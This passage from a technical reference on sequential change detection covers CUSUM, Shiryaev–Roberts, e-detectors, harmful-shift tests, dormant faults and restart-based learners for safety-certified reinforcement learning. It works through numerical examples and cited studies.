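If each of 1,000 streams has its own Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, raising an alarm when any of them reaches one million gives an ARL of at least 1,000. This is because alarming when the average of the statistics reaches 1,000 gives an ARL of at least 1,000, and a single statistic at one million is enough to bring the average to that level. The alarm on any single stream therefore never comes before the alarm on the average. On the logarithmic scale, the threshold rises from 6.9 to 13.8. The same threshold works for CUSUM, whose statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

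In the running example, monitoring a thousand times as many streams doubles the delay, from 14 episodes to 28. The extra delay is worthwhile if the change shows up in one stream that the learner would otherwise have missed, but it brings no benefit if the learner could have predicted which stream would change.

### Rare false alarms or probably none

A test with an ARL of 1,000 episodes can raise a false alarm well before episode 1,000. Without a change, the time to the first alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, as Xie and colleagues note. If the ARL is exactly 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is therefore about 18 percent in the first 200 episodes and 63 percent in the first 1,000. A false alarm is practically certain if the test runs long enough.

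This matters for a safety-checked learner because its certificate limits the probability of a mistake, typically to 5 percent. The corresponding limit for a detector is on the probability of false alarm (PFA), and it is easy to obtain for a fixed period. Saha and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that for a broad family of detectors, including Shiryaev–Roberts, the PFA within m steps is at most m/A. Setting A to 20,000 therefore keeps the PFA over 1,000 episodes to at most 5 percent. The log-threshold is then 9.9, and the delay is about 20 episodes.

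Without a fixed period, the learner needs a statistic that will probably never raise a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, point out that a small modification of Shiryaev–Roberts achieves this. Each possible change-point s gets a weight π_s, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and the statistic is the weighted sum of the likelihood ratios since each s. If there is no change, its expected value never exceeds 1, instead of growing by 1 per episode, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

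The drawback is that the detection delay depends on when the change occurs. The infinitely many weights must add up to at most 1, so late change-points receive very small weights and require more evidence to detect. Saha and Ramdas use weights proportional to 1/(s × (1 + log s)²), which shrink almost as slowly as possible. With α = 0.05, the delays in the running example are approximately as follows.

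| Episodes before the jump | Delay with PFA 0.05 for ever | Delay with ARL 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 14 |
| 20,000 | 36 | 14 |
| 2,000,000 | 47 | 14 |

When a test controls the probability of false alarm (PFA), its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. The delay has no upper limit, so the worst-case delay, as Lorden and Pollak define it, is infinite. Controlling the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm instead makes the delay independent of the time of the change, but the test keeps raising false alarms.

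Whether to control the average run length (ARL) or limit the total probability of a false alarm depends on what an alarm triggers. If a false alarm only sends the learner to the fallback policy for a while, an occasional one is tolerable and ARL control suits the problem. If each alarm triggers something irreversible, such as scrapping a machine, a limit on the total probability is easier to justify. Setting the threshold according to the harm from false alarms and delays is part of designing the whole detection and re-certification cycle.

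### Unknown size of change: the generalized likelihood ratio

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both require f1, but a learner rarely has a description of the new regime before it arrives. The generalized likelihood ratio test, or GLR, tries every possible new regime within a family and keeps the one that fits best. Its statistic is

G_n = max over k, and over θ, of the sum of log( f_θ(x_i)/f0(x_i) ) for i = k, …, n,

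where θ stands for the unknown parameters of the new regime. For a normal distribution with an unknown new mean, the best-fitting θ is just the average return since k. In the running example, the evidence from the last m episodes becomes m × (average − 0.70)²/0.08, and G_n is the largest such value over all m. Fourteen episodes that average 0.50 give 7.0, and 55 episodes that average 0.60 give 6.9. The test therefore adapts to the size of the change, and as the ARL grows, its delay approaches log(ARL)/D for whichever change occurs.

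GLR lacks CUSUM's simple false-alarm guarantee. Without a change, the ratio f_θ/f0 averages 1 for any θ fixed in advance, but GLR chooses θ to fit the same returns it then tests, so the maximized ratio tends to exceed 1. A safety test shouldn't reuse the data that selected the candidate for the same reason. GLR's threshold has to come from simulation or from approximations that are accurate only for large ARLs.

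GLR also takes more computing because it generally has to store all past returns and recheck every possible change-point, so the work per episode grows with time. Limiting the search to the last w episodes caps this work. Wang and Xie give the condition w ≥ log(ARL)/D_min, where D_min is the divergence for the smallest change worth detecting. To detect a fall of 0.05 at an ARL of 1,000, the window must cover about 220 episodes.

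Adaptive CUSUM avoids both problems. It estimates θ from earlier returns only and uses that estimate to score the next one. Because the estimate is fixed before the return arrives, the ratio averages 1 again and the bound e^h holds. Wang and Xie report that a window on the order of the square root of log(ARL) is enough for the estimate, because estimating the new regime takes fewer returns than showing that it differs from the old one. However, adaptive CUSUM scores the first few returns after a jump with a poor estimate, which adds to the delay.

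### Bayesian run-length detection

Another approach gives the unknown change-point a probability distribution. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev studied the case where a change occurs in each episode with a fixed probability ρ. The alarm sounds when the probability that the change has already happened is high enough. Here PFA means the chance that the alarm comes before the change, averaged over the possible change-points. Shiryaev proved that no other rule has a shorter average delay at the same PFA. With ρ = 1/1,000 and an alarm at 95 percent, the evidence must favor a change by about 19,000 to 1, which takes up to about 20 episodes in the running example. The delay doesn't grow when the change comes later, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the assumed value of ρ is.

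Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, extended this approach to repeated changes between unknown regimes. They calculate the probability of each possible run length, the number of observations since the last change-point. The user supplies a hazard function H, which gives the chance that a run of a given length ends at the next step, and a model that predicts the next observation from those in the current run. The algorithm performs three steps for each new return x.

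1. For each run length r, multiply its probability by the predicted probability of x given the last r returns.
2. Split each result. A share of 1 − H moves to run length r + 1, and a share of H moves to run length zero.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

After a jump, the long run predicts the new returns badly, so probability shifts at every step to a run that began at the jump. Adams and MacKay tried the method on well-drilling measurements, where the average jumps between rock layers. With H = 1/250, the run length dropped to zero at points that matched the visible jumps in the data.

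The method gives the exact probability of each run length if the hazard function and the model are correct. It doesn't include an alarm rule, and Adams and MacKay prove no bound on false alarms or delay. The hazard acts as a hidden threshold because it sets the initial odds against a change. At H = 1/250, these odds are about 250 to 1, and in the running example it takes roughly 11 episodes to overcome them even if the new distribution is known. A user who enters a hazard of 1/10,000 because the machine seems reliable raises the delay to about 18 episodes. The computation per step grows with the number of observations, but dropping run lengths with negligible probability keeps the average constant.

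Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, add an alarm rule with guarantees. Their version is for observations with a finite number of outcomes, such as the next state in an MDP. The test keeps a forecaster for each possible starting time s. Each forecaster predicts the next outcome from the outcome frequencies since s, and its weight shrinks when it predicts poorly. As soon as any later forecaster has more weight than the one that started at the last restart, the test declares a change and restarts. The initial weight of each new forecaster, η, controls the trade-off between false alarms and delay.

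If η is small enough, the chance of a false alarm between a restart and the next change-point is at most δ. If η is also large enough, the delay is of order log(1/δ)/D when the period before the change is long. Alami and colleagues suggest setting η to about 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the last restart, and write that this meets both conditions, but their false-alarm theorem requires a much smaller η. With two outcomes, 200 observations and δ = 0.05, η must be below one in a million, whereas 1/n is 0.005. The suggested setting worked well in their simulations and may do so in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it. For the proof to apply, η must shrink as the segment gets longer, and the delay then grows with the logarithm of the change-point's date, as it does for other tests that limit the PFA.

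### E-processes and e-detectors

All the tests so far need a formula for the distribution of returns before the change. E-detectors avoid this by replacing the likelihood ratio with e-processes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, whatever rule decides when to stop and look.

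Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain e-processes as betting in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if it were true. If the null is true, no strategy makes money on average, even one that quits while ahead, so multiplying the money by 1,000 is strong evidence against it. The likelihood ratio is the best bet when the null and alternative distributions are both known, but valid bets exist for many problems without a likelihood ratio.

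An e-process tests whether the data have fitted the null hypothesis since a fixed starting point. To detect a change at an unknown time, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process in every episode and add them up. In the betting version, a new gambler arrives each episode with one unit. As long as nothing changes, the gamblers' total wealth averages no more than the number of episodes, which is the amount they brought in. A statistic M is an e-detector if, when nothing changes, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time.

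The alarm sounds when M reaches A, so M is at least A at that moment and the expected time of the alarm is also at least A. This proof of the ARL guarantee doesn't require a large A, a known distribution or independent observations. Shin and colleagues also define a version that, like CUSUM, keeps only the largest e-process. They recommend the sum unless the user can compute a tighter threshold, because with the same threshold the sum is faster and has the same guarantee.

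One demonstration of the method used the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. The old regime was any sequence of games with an average difference of −1 or less, and the only other assumption was that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after star LeBron James rejoined the team.

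### Bets on a bounded return

Returns between 0 and 1 suit this approach well. Ram and Ramdas designed a detector for a rise in the mean of bounded observations, and reversing the scale turns it into one for a fall in returns. The user picks a baseline b and treats any mean return of at least b as "no change". A gambler who stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth multiplies it in each episode by

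1 + λ × (b − x)/(1 − b).

With b = 0.70 and λ = 1, a return of 0.40 doubles a gambler's money, a return of 0.70 leaves it unchanged, and a return of 1 reduces it to zero. If the mean return is at least b, the multiplier averages at most 1. The best λ depends on the new regime, which is unknown, so the detector divides each gambler's initial unit among many values of λ.

Ram and Ramdas prove that the ARL is at least the chosen threshold for every distribution on the interval consistent with the baseline. For large ARLs the delay is about log(ARL)/KL_inf, where KL_inf is the divergence between the new distribution and the "no change" distribution hardest to tell apart from it. No detector with the same guarantee has a smaller first-order delay. They also show that KL_inf is at least 2Δ², where Δ is the distance between the new mean and the baseline. In the running example with b = 0.70, the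 delay is therefore at most about 86 episodes at an ARL of 1,000.

The actual delay depends on how widely the returns vary. If every episode returned either 1 or 0, the delay would be 79 episodes, close to that limit. It is much shorter when the standard deviation is 0.2. The table assumes that returns after the jump follow a symmetric beta distribution with a mean of 0.50.

| Baseline b | KL_inf | Delay at ARL 1,000 |
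|---|---|---|
| 0.70, the true mean before the jump | 0.41 | 17 |
| 0.667, the certificate's lower bound | 0.30 | 23 |
| 0.60, the required level | 0.12 | 58 |

In the first row, the test whose guarantee holds for all bounded distributions detects the change only about 3 episodes later than CUSUM, which had to be given both distributions. Dividing the initial unit among ten values of λ adds log(10), or 2.3, to the test's threshold and about 6 episodes to its delay.

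The baselines in the other two rows solve a problem that CUSUM left open, which is that a learner doesn't know the certified policy's true mean. The learner does know the certificate's lower bound of 0.667. If the certificate is correct, a detector with that baseline has a valid ARL however far above 0.667 the true mean lies. With a baseline of 0.60, an alarm is false only if the policy still meets its requirement, and harmless changes, such as a fall from 0.70 to 0.65, don't count as changes. But the detector then has to distinguish 0.50 from 0.60 instead of from 0.70, which more than triples the delay.

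### When neither regime is known

A baseline is still prior knowledge, which the learner lacks for some signals. It may want an alarm for any change in the distribution, in either direction. Saha and Ramdas run a separate e-detector to test each distribution R that could have produced all the data without a change, and use the smallest result as their statistic. An alarm therefore means that no single distribution explains all the data.

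The ARL is at least the threshold A, and weighting the starting times controls the PFA as before. For bounded means, the delay has the same first-order form as with a known baseline, log(A) divided by a divergence, but only if the period before the change is long compared with log(A), because the early data serve as the baseline. If the environment jumps after three episodes, the detector has very little data to compare the new returns with, and a jump before the first episode is undetectable in principle.

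The less is known about the returns, the smaller the divergence D. In the running example, D is 0.5 for normal returns with a known standard deviation. If the detector must allow for any standard deviation, Saha and Ramdas's formula gives D = ½ × log(2), or about 0.35, and the delay rises from 14 to about 20 episodes. A second version of their detector learns the standard deviation from the period before the change and recovers D = 0.5 when that period is long enough.

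A detector that limits its PFA for every possible distribution will probably never raise an alarm if all the data come from the new regime, since that regime could equally well have been the original one. Even if a few episodes from the old regime come first, there is always some chance that the alarm never comes, so the average delay is infinite. Saha and Ramdas instead prove delay bounds that hold with high probability.

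The method also needs more computation than CUSUM, which updates a single running number. For normal returns, the exact detector has to update an e-process for every past starting time, so the total work grows with the square of the number of episodes. That is practical for a few thousand episodes, but much less so for a stream that produces a new observation at every time step.

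## Which signal to monitor, and which changes it can show

The tests in the previous section accept any stream of numbers, and the running example gave them one return per episode. A deployed learner records much more, including every state, action and reward along the way. The choice of stream matters because the detection delay is about log(ARL)/D, and D depends on how far the change moves that stream relative to its noise. If a change doesn't move the stream at all, D is zero and no test on that stream can detect it. (As before, calculations on invented numbers are this reference's own, and they assume normal distributions unless the text says otherwise.)

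### Four streams compared

| Stream | Reacts to | Misses | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of the deployed policy | Changes in the total reward per episode | Gains and losses that cancel within an episode | Moderate, but only one value per episode |
| Rewards within an episode | Changes in the reward at particular time steps | Changes that haven't yet affected any reward | High at some steps, with correlated values |
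| Errors of a learned model | Changes in how states follow from actions, harmful or not | Changes in the reward rule, unless the model also predicts rewards | Low if the model is accurate |
| Importance-weighted returns of other policies | Changes in what those policies would earn | Changes to actions the deployed policy never takes | Very high |

Returns are the most direct signal to monitor, because the certificate is a statement about their mean. But detecting a change from them is slow, since an episode of a thousand steps yields only one return.

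A learned model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the detector monitors the prediction error at every step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a damaged joint shifts the average error by a fifth of the error's standard deviation. Each step then adds 0.02 to the evidence, so a whole episode adds 2. With one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps, the detection delay is about 6 episodes, compared with 14 when monitoring the returns in the running example.

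*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a monitor that uses individual transitions but not prediction errors. In 168 trials with a disturbed environment, its median detection delay was 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for a reward monitor. Both raised an alarm when a value moved more than three standard deviations from normal. That rule doesn't ensure equal false-alarm rates, so part of the difference could arise because the transition monitor was set to be more sensitive.

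Model errors have no direct connection to performance. A new floor covering changes how a robot's wheels grip, and the errors rise even if the robot completes its task as well as before. They can also rise without any change in the environment if the robot enters a state that was rare in the model's training data.

Of the four streams, only importance-weighted returns estimate how policies not in use would perform. However, weighting multiplied the variance by about 60 in the two-action example in the first section, and the detection delay grows in proportion to the variance. The same increase in the running example would lengthen the delay in detecting a fall of 0.20 from 14 episodes to about 830.

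### A test for falling rewards

Adding up an episode's rewards discards information about when each reward occurred. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test that keeps this information. The policy stays fixed, and the test uses a reference set of past episodes to estimate the mean reward at each time step and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the reward varies at each step and how strongly the rewards at any two steps vary together. The test assumes that episodes are independent but allows any dependence between rewards within an episode.

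If every expected reward falls by the same amount and the rewards are jointly normal, the most powerful test uses a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights are

w = Σ⁻¹1,

where 1 is a column of ones. The test declares a deterioration when the weighted sum is too low.

For independent rewards, each weight is one divided by the variance. Suppose an episode has two rewards with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and both means fall by 0.1. The plain sum falls by 0.2, but the second reward gives it a standard deviation of about 1, so at an ARL of 1,000 the delay is about 350 episodes. The optimal weights, 100 and 1, make the noisier second reward almost irrelevant and cut the delay to about 14 episodes.

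Correlation changes the weights further. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the second weight becomes negative, about −5 compared with 127 for the first. The test then uses the second reward mainly to estimate and subtract the noise it shares with the first.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that for long records the weighted test is at least as powerful as the plain mean against a uniform fall, even if the rewards aren't normal. Their measure of the gain is

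G² = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ1)/T²,

where T is the number of steps in an episode. G² is roughly the factor by which the number of episodes needed for detection shrinks. It is about 25 in the two-reward example, and it is large whenever some steps are much noisier than others. For deteriorations that affect only part of an episode, a second version of the test transforms the rewards by Σ⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest results.

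### Setting the false-alarm rate by resampling

The usual threshold formulas assume independent observations, so they don't apply to rewards within an episode. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by simulation instead:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into a long artificial record in which nothing changes.
2. Run the complete monitoring procedure on this record and note the smallest p-value it produces. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme when nothing has changed.)
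3. Repeat many times, and set the alarm threshold so that only 5 percent of the artificial records would trigger an alarm.

Because the episodes stay whole, the artificial record keeps the correlations between rewards within each episode. The procedure may combine several tests, or use both short and long windows of past episodes, and the simulation accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm. The 5 percent limit applies to the PFA over a fixed period, which was 30 or 50 episodes in the experiments. If false alarms continue at that rate, the ARL is roughly 600 to 1,000 episodes.

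The experiments used three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged "cheetah" run, and making a humanoid walk. False-alarm rates stayed close to 5 percent throughout. When the penalty for using force increased, the new tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the plain mean, CUSUM and a standard multivariate test often missed it. In the pendulum task, the plain mean didn't detect the change even when the penalty tripled.

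The pendulum's reward variance varies by up to five orders of magnitude between time steps, which explains the size of the gain. In the cheetah task, most of the noise comes late in the episode. The standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information. The weighted test doesn't have this problem, and it can raise an alarm mid-episode.

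The thousands of reference episodes used in the main experiments may not be necessary. In the cheetah task, 300 were enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably. However, putting heavy weights on a few steps makes the weighted test vulnerable. It failed with a longer pendulum, where the heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while some others fell. Combining the partial version with the plain mean and the multivariate test worked reasonably well in every scenario.

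With a shorter pendulum, the weighted test raised an alarm even though the average reward had gone up. Greenberg and Mannor consider this an advantage because a small change may be the start of a larger one. But if the certificate covers only the mean return, the policy still meets its requirement when the alarm is raised.

### Testing for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts, which change the data without much effect on performance. They study prediction models and measure performance by risk, the expected value of a loss such as the error rate. Any bounded loss works, so for a policy with returns between 0 and 1, the loss can be 1 minus the return. In the running example, the certified policy's risk is then 0.30 before the jump and 0.50 after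 it, and the required return of 0.60 is a risk of 0.40.

The test compares two hypotheses:

H0: R_t ≤ R_0 + ε for every t

H1: R_t > R_0 + ε for some t

R_0 is the risk before deployment, R_t is the average risk over the first t observations since deployment, and the tolerance ε is the largest increase in risk the user will accept.

1. From held-out data, compute an upper confidence bound U on R_0 that is wrong with probability at most δ/2.
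2. After each new observation, compute a lower bound L_t on R_t. The chance that any of these bounds is ever wrong must also be at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

If H0 is true and both kinds of bound are correct, then L_t ≤ R_t ≤ R_0 + ε ≤ U + ε, so the alarm does not go off. A false alarm therefore requires a wrong bound, and the probability that any bound is ever wrong is at most δ.

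The bounds in step 2 form a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Ordinary confidence bounds lack this property because each recalculation is another chance to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate this with an ordinary bound designed to fail 10 percent of the time. It failed at that rate at any single sample size, but under continuous monitoring the share of runs with at least one failure soon rose well above 10 percent.

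A user can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit, which suits a certified policy because its required level is already known. In the running example, the alarm would sound once the user can be confident that the average risk exceeds 0.40. Harmless falls in the mean return then don't count as changes, as with the e-detector whose baseline is 0.60.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on artificially distorted images. In the first experiment, a network was trained on clean handwritten digits, and a distortion counted as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Of the distortions, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though it looks the mildest to a person. In the second experiment, a model gave each photograph several possible labels, which were meant to include the correct one 90 percent of the time. Of three levels of added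 fog, only the densest consistently reduced that rate by more than the tolerance of 5 points. A test for any change at all could correctly have raised an alarm in all of these cases.

### Monitoring with few or no labels

The risk test needs the true outcome, or label, for each case it monitors. A robot usually observes its own rewards, but some rewards arrive months late, and others depend on human judgement, such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

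*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. These predictions are usually poor, so averaging them gives an unreliable risk estimate. Instead, the method flags cases whose predicted error exceeds a threshold and monitors their share. It uses labelled data from before deployment to set the threshold so that at most about a fifth of the flags are wrong. The second model only has to rank most cases correctly.

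In a test on US census data, models trained to predict income in one state were applied to other states and years. The flagging method detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, while averaging the predicted errors detected 1 percent. About 2 percent of the flagging method's alarms were false, compared with 19 percent for averaging.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of cases wrongly flagged as high-error doesn't rise after deployment, and checking this requires labels. The method's detector also uses only the model's inputs, so it misses increases in error that occur without a change in those inputs. For example, if a recession makes more borrowers default while loan applications look the same as before, a lending model's errors increase but the share of flagged applications doesn't.

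Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid this blind spot by using a few true labels. Another model supplies synthetic labels for the remaining cases. In its simplest form, their risk estimate is

average loss on unlabelled cases, using synthetic labels + average of (true loss − synthetic loss) on labelled cases.

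The second term corrects the bias of the synthetic labels, so the estimate is right on average however bad they are. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the labelling model, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. Good synthetic labels reduce the estimate's variance, which tightens the bounds and triggers the alarm sooner.

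The gains were modest. For increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step, compared with step 800 with the true labels alone. A label-free method from Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, raised no alarm in the period studied. They acknowledge that their test can be too conservative, because it computes a lower bound on a lower bound on the risk. Most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25 percent, so the delays would be longer at the 5 percent typical of a safety test.

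### The problem with averaging since deployment

All these versions test the average risk since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent jump, as it did with the constant fit in the section on forecasts. If the policy in the running example was deployed at episode 1, H0 stays true for 200 episodes after the jump, and any alarm before then would be false. Bounds three standard errors wide would add about 140 episodes to the delay. If the jump came after 2,000 episodes instead of 200, the average would take another 2,000 to reach 0.60. The e-detector with a baseline of 0.60 needs about 58 episodes in either case.

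An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the same lag. They monitored a small language model, which began at step 200 to receive questions that were too hard for it. The average risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects H0. Each test averages only the data since it started, so a test that starts at the jump contains no old data. The guarantee changes from a limit on the PFA to an ARL of at least 1/δ. A δ of 0.05 guarantees an ARL of only 20, and guaranteeing an ARL of 1,000 requires a δ of 0.001.

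*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the null hypothesis to one in which the expected loss stays within the limit at every time, and tests it by betting. This removes the average from the hypothesis, but the betting strategy still affects how quickly the test detects a change. In the running example, a gambler who bets against a mean return of 0.60 from the start, with a fixed stake of half the current wealth, loses almost everything in the 200 good episodes. Winning it back takes about 400 episodes after the jump. To shorten this delay, the gambler has to bet less while losing, or new gamblers have to keep joining, as they do in an e-detector.

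Zhang and colleagues say they use the average because they want to detect persistent deterioration, not momentary violations. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model has been worth using. But certifying a policy requires knowing whether it is good enough now, and data from before the jump are misleading for that purpose.

### Benign for one policy, harmful for another

Whether a shift is benign or harmful depends on the policy. In the two-action example, the current policy mostly chooses A, which returns 0.4, while the candidate mostly chooses B, which returns 0.8. If B's return drops to 0.4, the current policy's mean falls from 0.48 to 0.40. With a tolerance of 0.10, that shift is benign, and a harm detector should not raise an alarm. But the candidate's mean falls from 0.72 to 0.40, so if it had been certified by a test with a required level of 0.60, that certificate would no longer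 be valid.

A learner that keeps candidate policies in reserve therefore needs two kinds of detector. The harm test on the deployed policy's returns determines whether that policy should keep acting. A test for any change, such as one on model errors, determines whether older data may still count in a candidate's safety test. More false alarms are acceptable from the second kind, since each one makes the learner discard some old data but doesn't remove a good policy from service.

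### Dormant changes

Some changes leave no trace in any of the four streams. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant under a policy if the sequences of states and actions that the policy produces have exactly the same distribution as before. For a policy π, this means

P_before(trajectory | π) = P_after(trajectory | π)

for trajectories of every length, until the learner switches to a different policy.

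The main example is an unused actuator, such as a robot joint that the current task doesn't require. If a fault leaves the joint's motor with 35 percent of its strength, a command of size a has the effect of a command of 0.35a. But the current policy always sends this motor a command of zero, so the robot moves exactly as it did before the fault.

A passive detector, which uses only the data the current policy produces, has no power against such a fault. The data have the same distribution with the fault as without it, so the KL divergence is zero and the fault doesn't change the chance of an alarm in any period. If the detector limits its PFA to 5 percent, the chance that it ever raises an alarm after the fault is also at most 5 percent. Importance weighting can't help either, because there is no data on actions that the policy never takes.

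This limit is stronger than the one on forecasting. Two environments with the same past become distinguishable once a jump affects the data, but a dormant change remains undetectable as long as the policy stays the same.

If the policy uses the faulty motor occasionally, the change isn't strictly dormant, but it may take a long time to detect. Suppose one episode in 100 uses the motor, and each of those episodes provides evidence of 0.5, the same as an episode after the jump in the running example. The average evidence per episode is then 0.005, so at an ARL of 1,000 the delay is about 1,400 episodes.

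A dormant change doesn't affect the current policy's certificate, because that policy's returns have the same distribution as before. The change becomes dangerous when the learner is about to deploy a policy that uses the motor. The old data show the motor at full strength and no alarm has sounded, so the new policy could pass a safety test on those data and then fail as soon as it lifts something heavy.

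### Probing and its risks

Finding a dormant fault requires probing, or taking actions that the current policy wouldn't take. Nguyen and Huynh's method, for instance, runs short diagnostic trajectories that each target one actuator, and compares the response with the predictions for a healthy actuator and a faulty one. The DARLING learner by Gerogiannis and colleagues runs probing episodes at a set frequency.

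The frequency of probing limits how quickly a change can be detected. If every twentieth episode is a probe that provides 2 nats of evidence, an alarm at an ARL of 1,000 takes about 70 episodes. Probing twice as often halves the delay but doubles the number of episodes spent on probing instead of the task.

Probing can also be dangerous. The certificate doesn't cover the probes, because it applies to the current policy, which never takes these actions. The fault a probe is meant to find could also make the probe harmful. For example, testing a vehicle's emergency brake at full speed is safe only if the brake works. The policy may even have learned to avoid an actuator because using it often led to accidents.

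Smaller probes reduce the risk but provide less evidence. If an actuator's response is proportional to the command, halving the command halves the shift in the data and quarters the evidence, so the learner needs four times as many probes. Where possible, it is better to probe when failure would do little harm, such as when the vehicle is parked, although probing a parked vehicle can't detect a brake that fails only when hot.

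The learner can also certify the probing along with the policy. A safety test can bound the mean return of a policy that probes in 5 percent of its episodes, as it can for any other policy. If the probing episodes in the running example earned 0.30 on average, the overall mean before the jump would be 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68, which is above the requirement. However, this figure describes probes of a healthy actuator, and a mean return can be acceptable even if a rare episode is disastrous. When no probe is acceptably safe, the learner can still refuse to certify any policy that relies on an actuator the current policy leaves idle.

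## Learners that restart when a change is detected

A detector only raises an alarm, and something else has to act on it. The most studied response is a three-step loop that restarts the learner.

1. Run a learner designed for an environment that never changes.
2. Send its data, or data collected specially for the purpose, to a change detector.
3. When the alarm sounds, erase what the learner has learned, clear the detector's records and return to step 1.

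Other learners discard old data without waiting for an alarm. Some learn only from a sliding window of recent episodes, and others restart on a fixed schedule. The window length or restart schedule has to match how often the environment changes, which the user rarely knows. In principle, restarting on an alarm avoids this requirement.

The usual yardstick for these learners is dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy for each episode's actual environment:

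regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of (V*_t − V_t).

V*_t is the highest mean return that any policy could earn in the environment of episode t, and V_t is the mean return of the policy the learner used. In the running example, suppose that no policy can earn more than 0.70. The certified policy has no regret before the jump and 0.20 per episode afterwards, so an alarm after 14 episodes limits the damage to 2.8. The fallback policy then adds 0.10 per episode for as long as it acts. (Calculations on invented numbers are again this reference's own.)

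### Switching between learned models

Erasing everything learned is wasteful if the old environment may come back. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents MBCD, a learner that keeps a separate model and policy for each regime it has met. Each model is an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state and reward as a normal distribution.

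At every time step, MBCD updates a CUSUM statistic for each stored model k:

W_k ← max(0, W_k + log( p_k(y)/p_current(y) )).

y is the observed next state and reward, and p_k(y) is the probability density that model k assigns to them. Another statistic, W_new, represents a regime that matches no stored model, and it rises when the current model's predictions miss by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. When any statistic passes the threshold h, MBCD switches to the corresponding regime. If the regime is an old one, MBCD immediately reuses its policy. If it is new, MBCD creates a model for it and trains a policy for it, starting from a copy of the latest one.

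Alegre and colleagues rely on the standard CUSUM guarantee, which assumes known distributions. MBCD has to learn its models, so it runs the test only after a warm-up period in each new regime, when the predictions of the ensemble's networks have begun to agree. The usual proof also doesn't cover W_new, which isn't a likelihood ratio between two fixed distributions because its hypothetical new regime changes with every observation.

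The threshold of h = 100 leaves a lot of room for such errors, since its nominal false-alarm rate is about 10^−43 per step. Even so, the alarms in the experiments came only a few steps after each change. To reach 100 in five steps, the evidence must grow by 20 per step, as it would with a shift of more than six standard deviations in a single variable. The changes must therefore have been much larger than the models' errors. With the same threshold on the returns in the running example, the delay would be about 200 episodes.

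The main experiment used a simulated cheetah that had to run at a target speed through changes of wind, joint faults and new target speeds. At first MBCD did about as well as MBPO, a similar learner with a single model, and both lost reward after each change. MBCD pulled ahead after about 160,000 steps, when earlier regimes began to return and it could reuse the policies it had learned for them. It never created a separate model for wind, which barely altered the cheetah's movements, and it lost little reward as a result. In another test, the regime changed every 25 steps, and the already trained MBCD almost matched an oracle that had the best policy for every regime and switched without delay.

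MBCD also received more reward than two meta-learning methods, which train in advance on many regimes so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. When random joints failed every 100 steps, MBCD's rewards were higher than theirs but more variable. In a maze with regimes unlike those in training, the meta-learners did poorly, while MBCD recovered after adapting briefly.

Reusing an old policy is also attractive for a safety-checked learner, but a high W_k only means that model k predicts better than the current model, and both may fit poorly. MBCD reuses the old policy without testing its return.

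Taposh Banerjee, Miao Liu and Jonathan How had applied quickest change detection to control a few years earlier, for the case where the models before and after the change are both known. Their strategy, which Alegre and colleagues cite as a forerunner, uses two thresholds. When the evidence of a change passes the lower threshold, the controller switches to the actions that best separate the two models, as measured by KL divergence. When the evidence passes the upper threshold, the controller adopts the best policy for the new model. The actions that separate the models earn less reward, so the controller uses them only once there is some evidence of a change.

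### Bayesian detection in an optimistic learner

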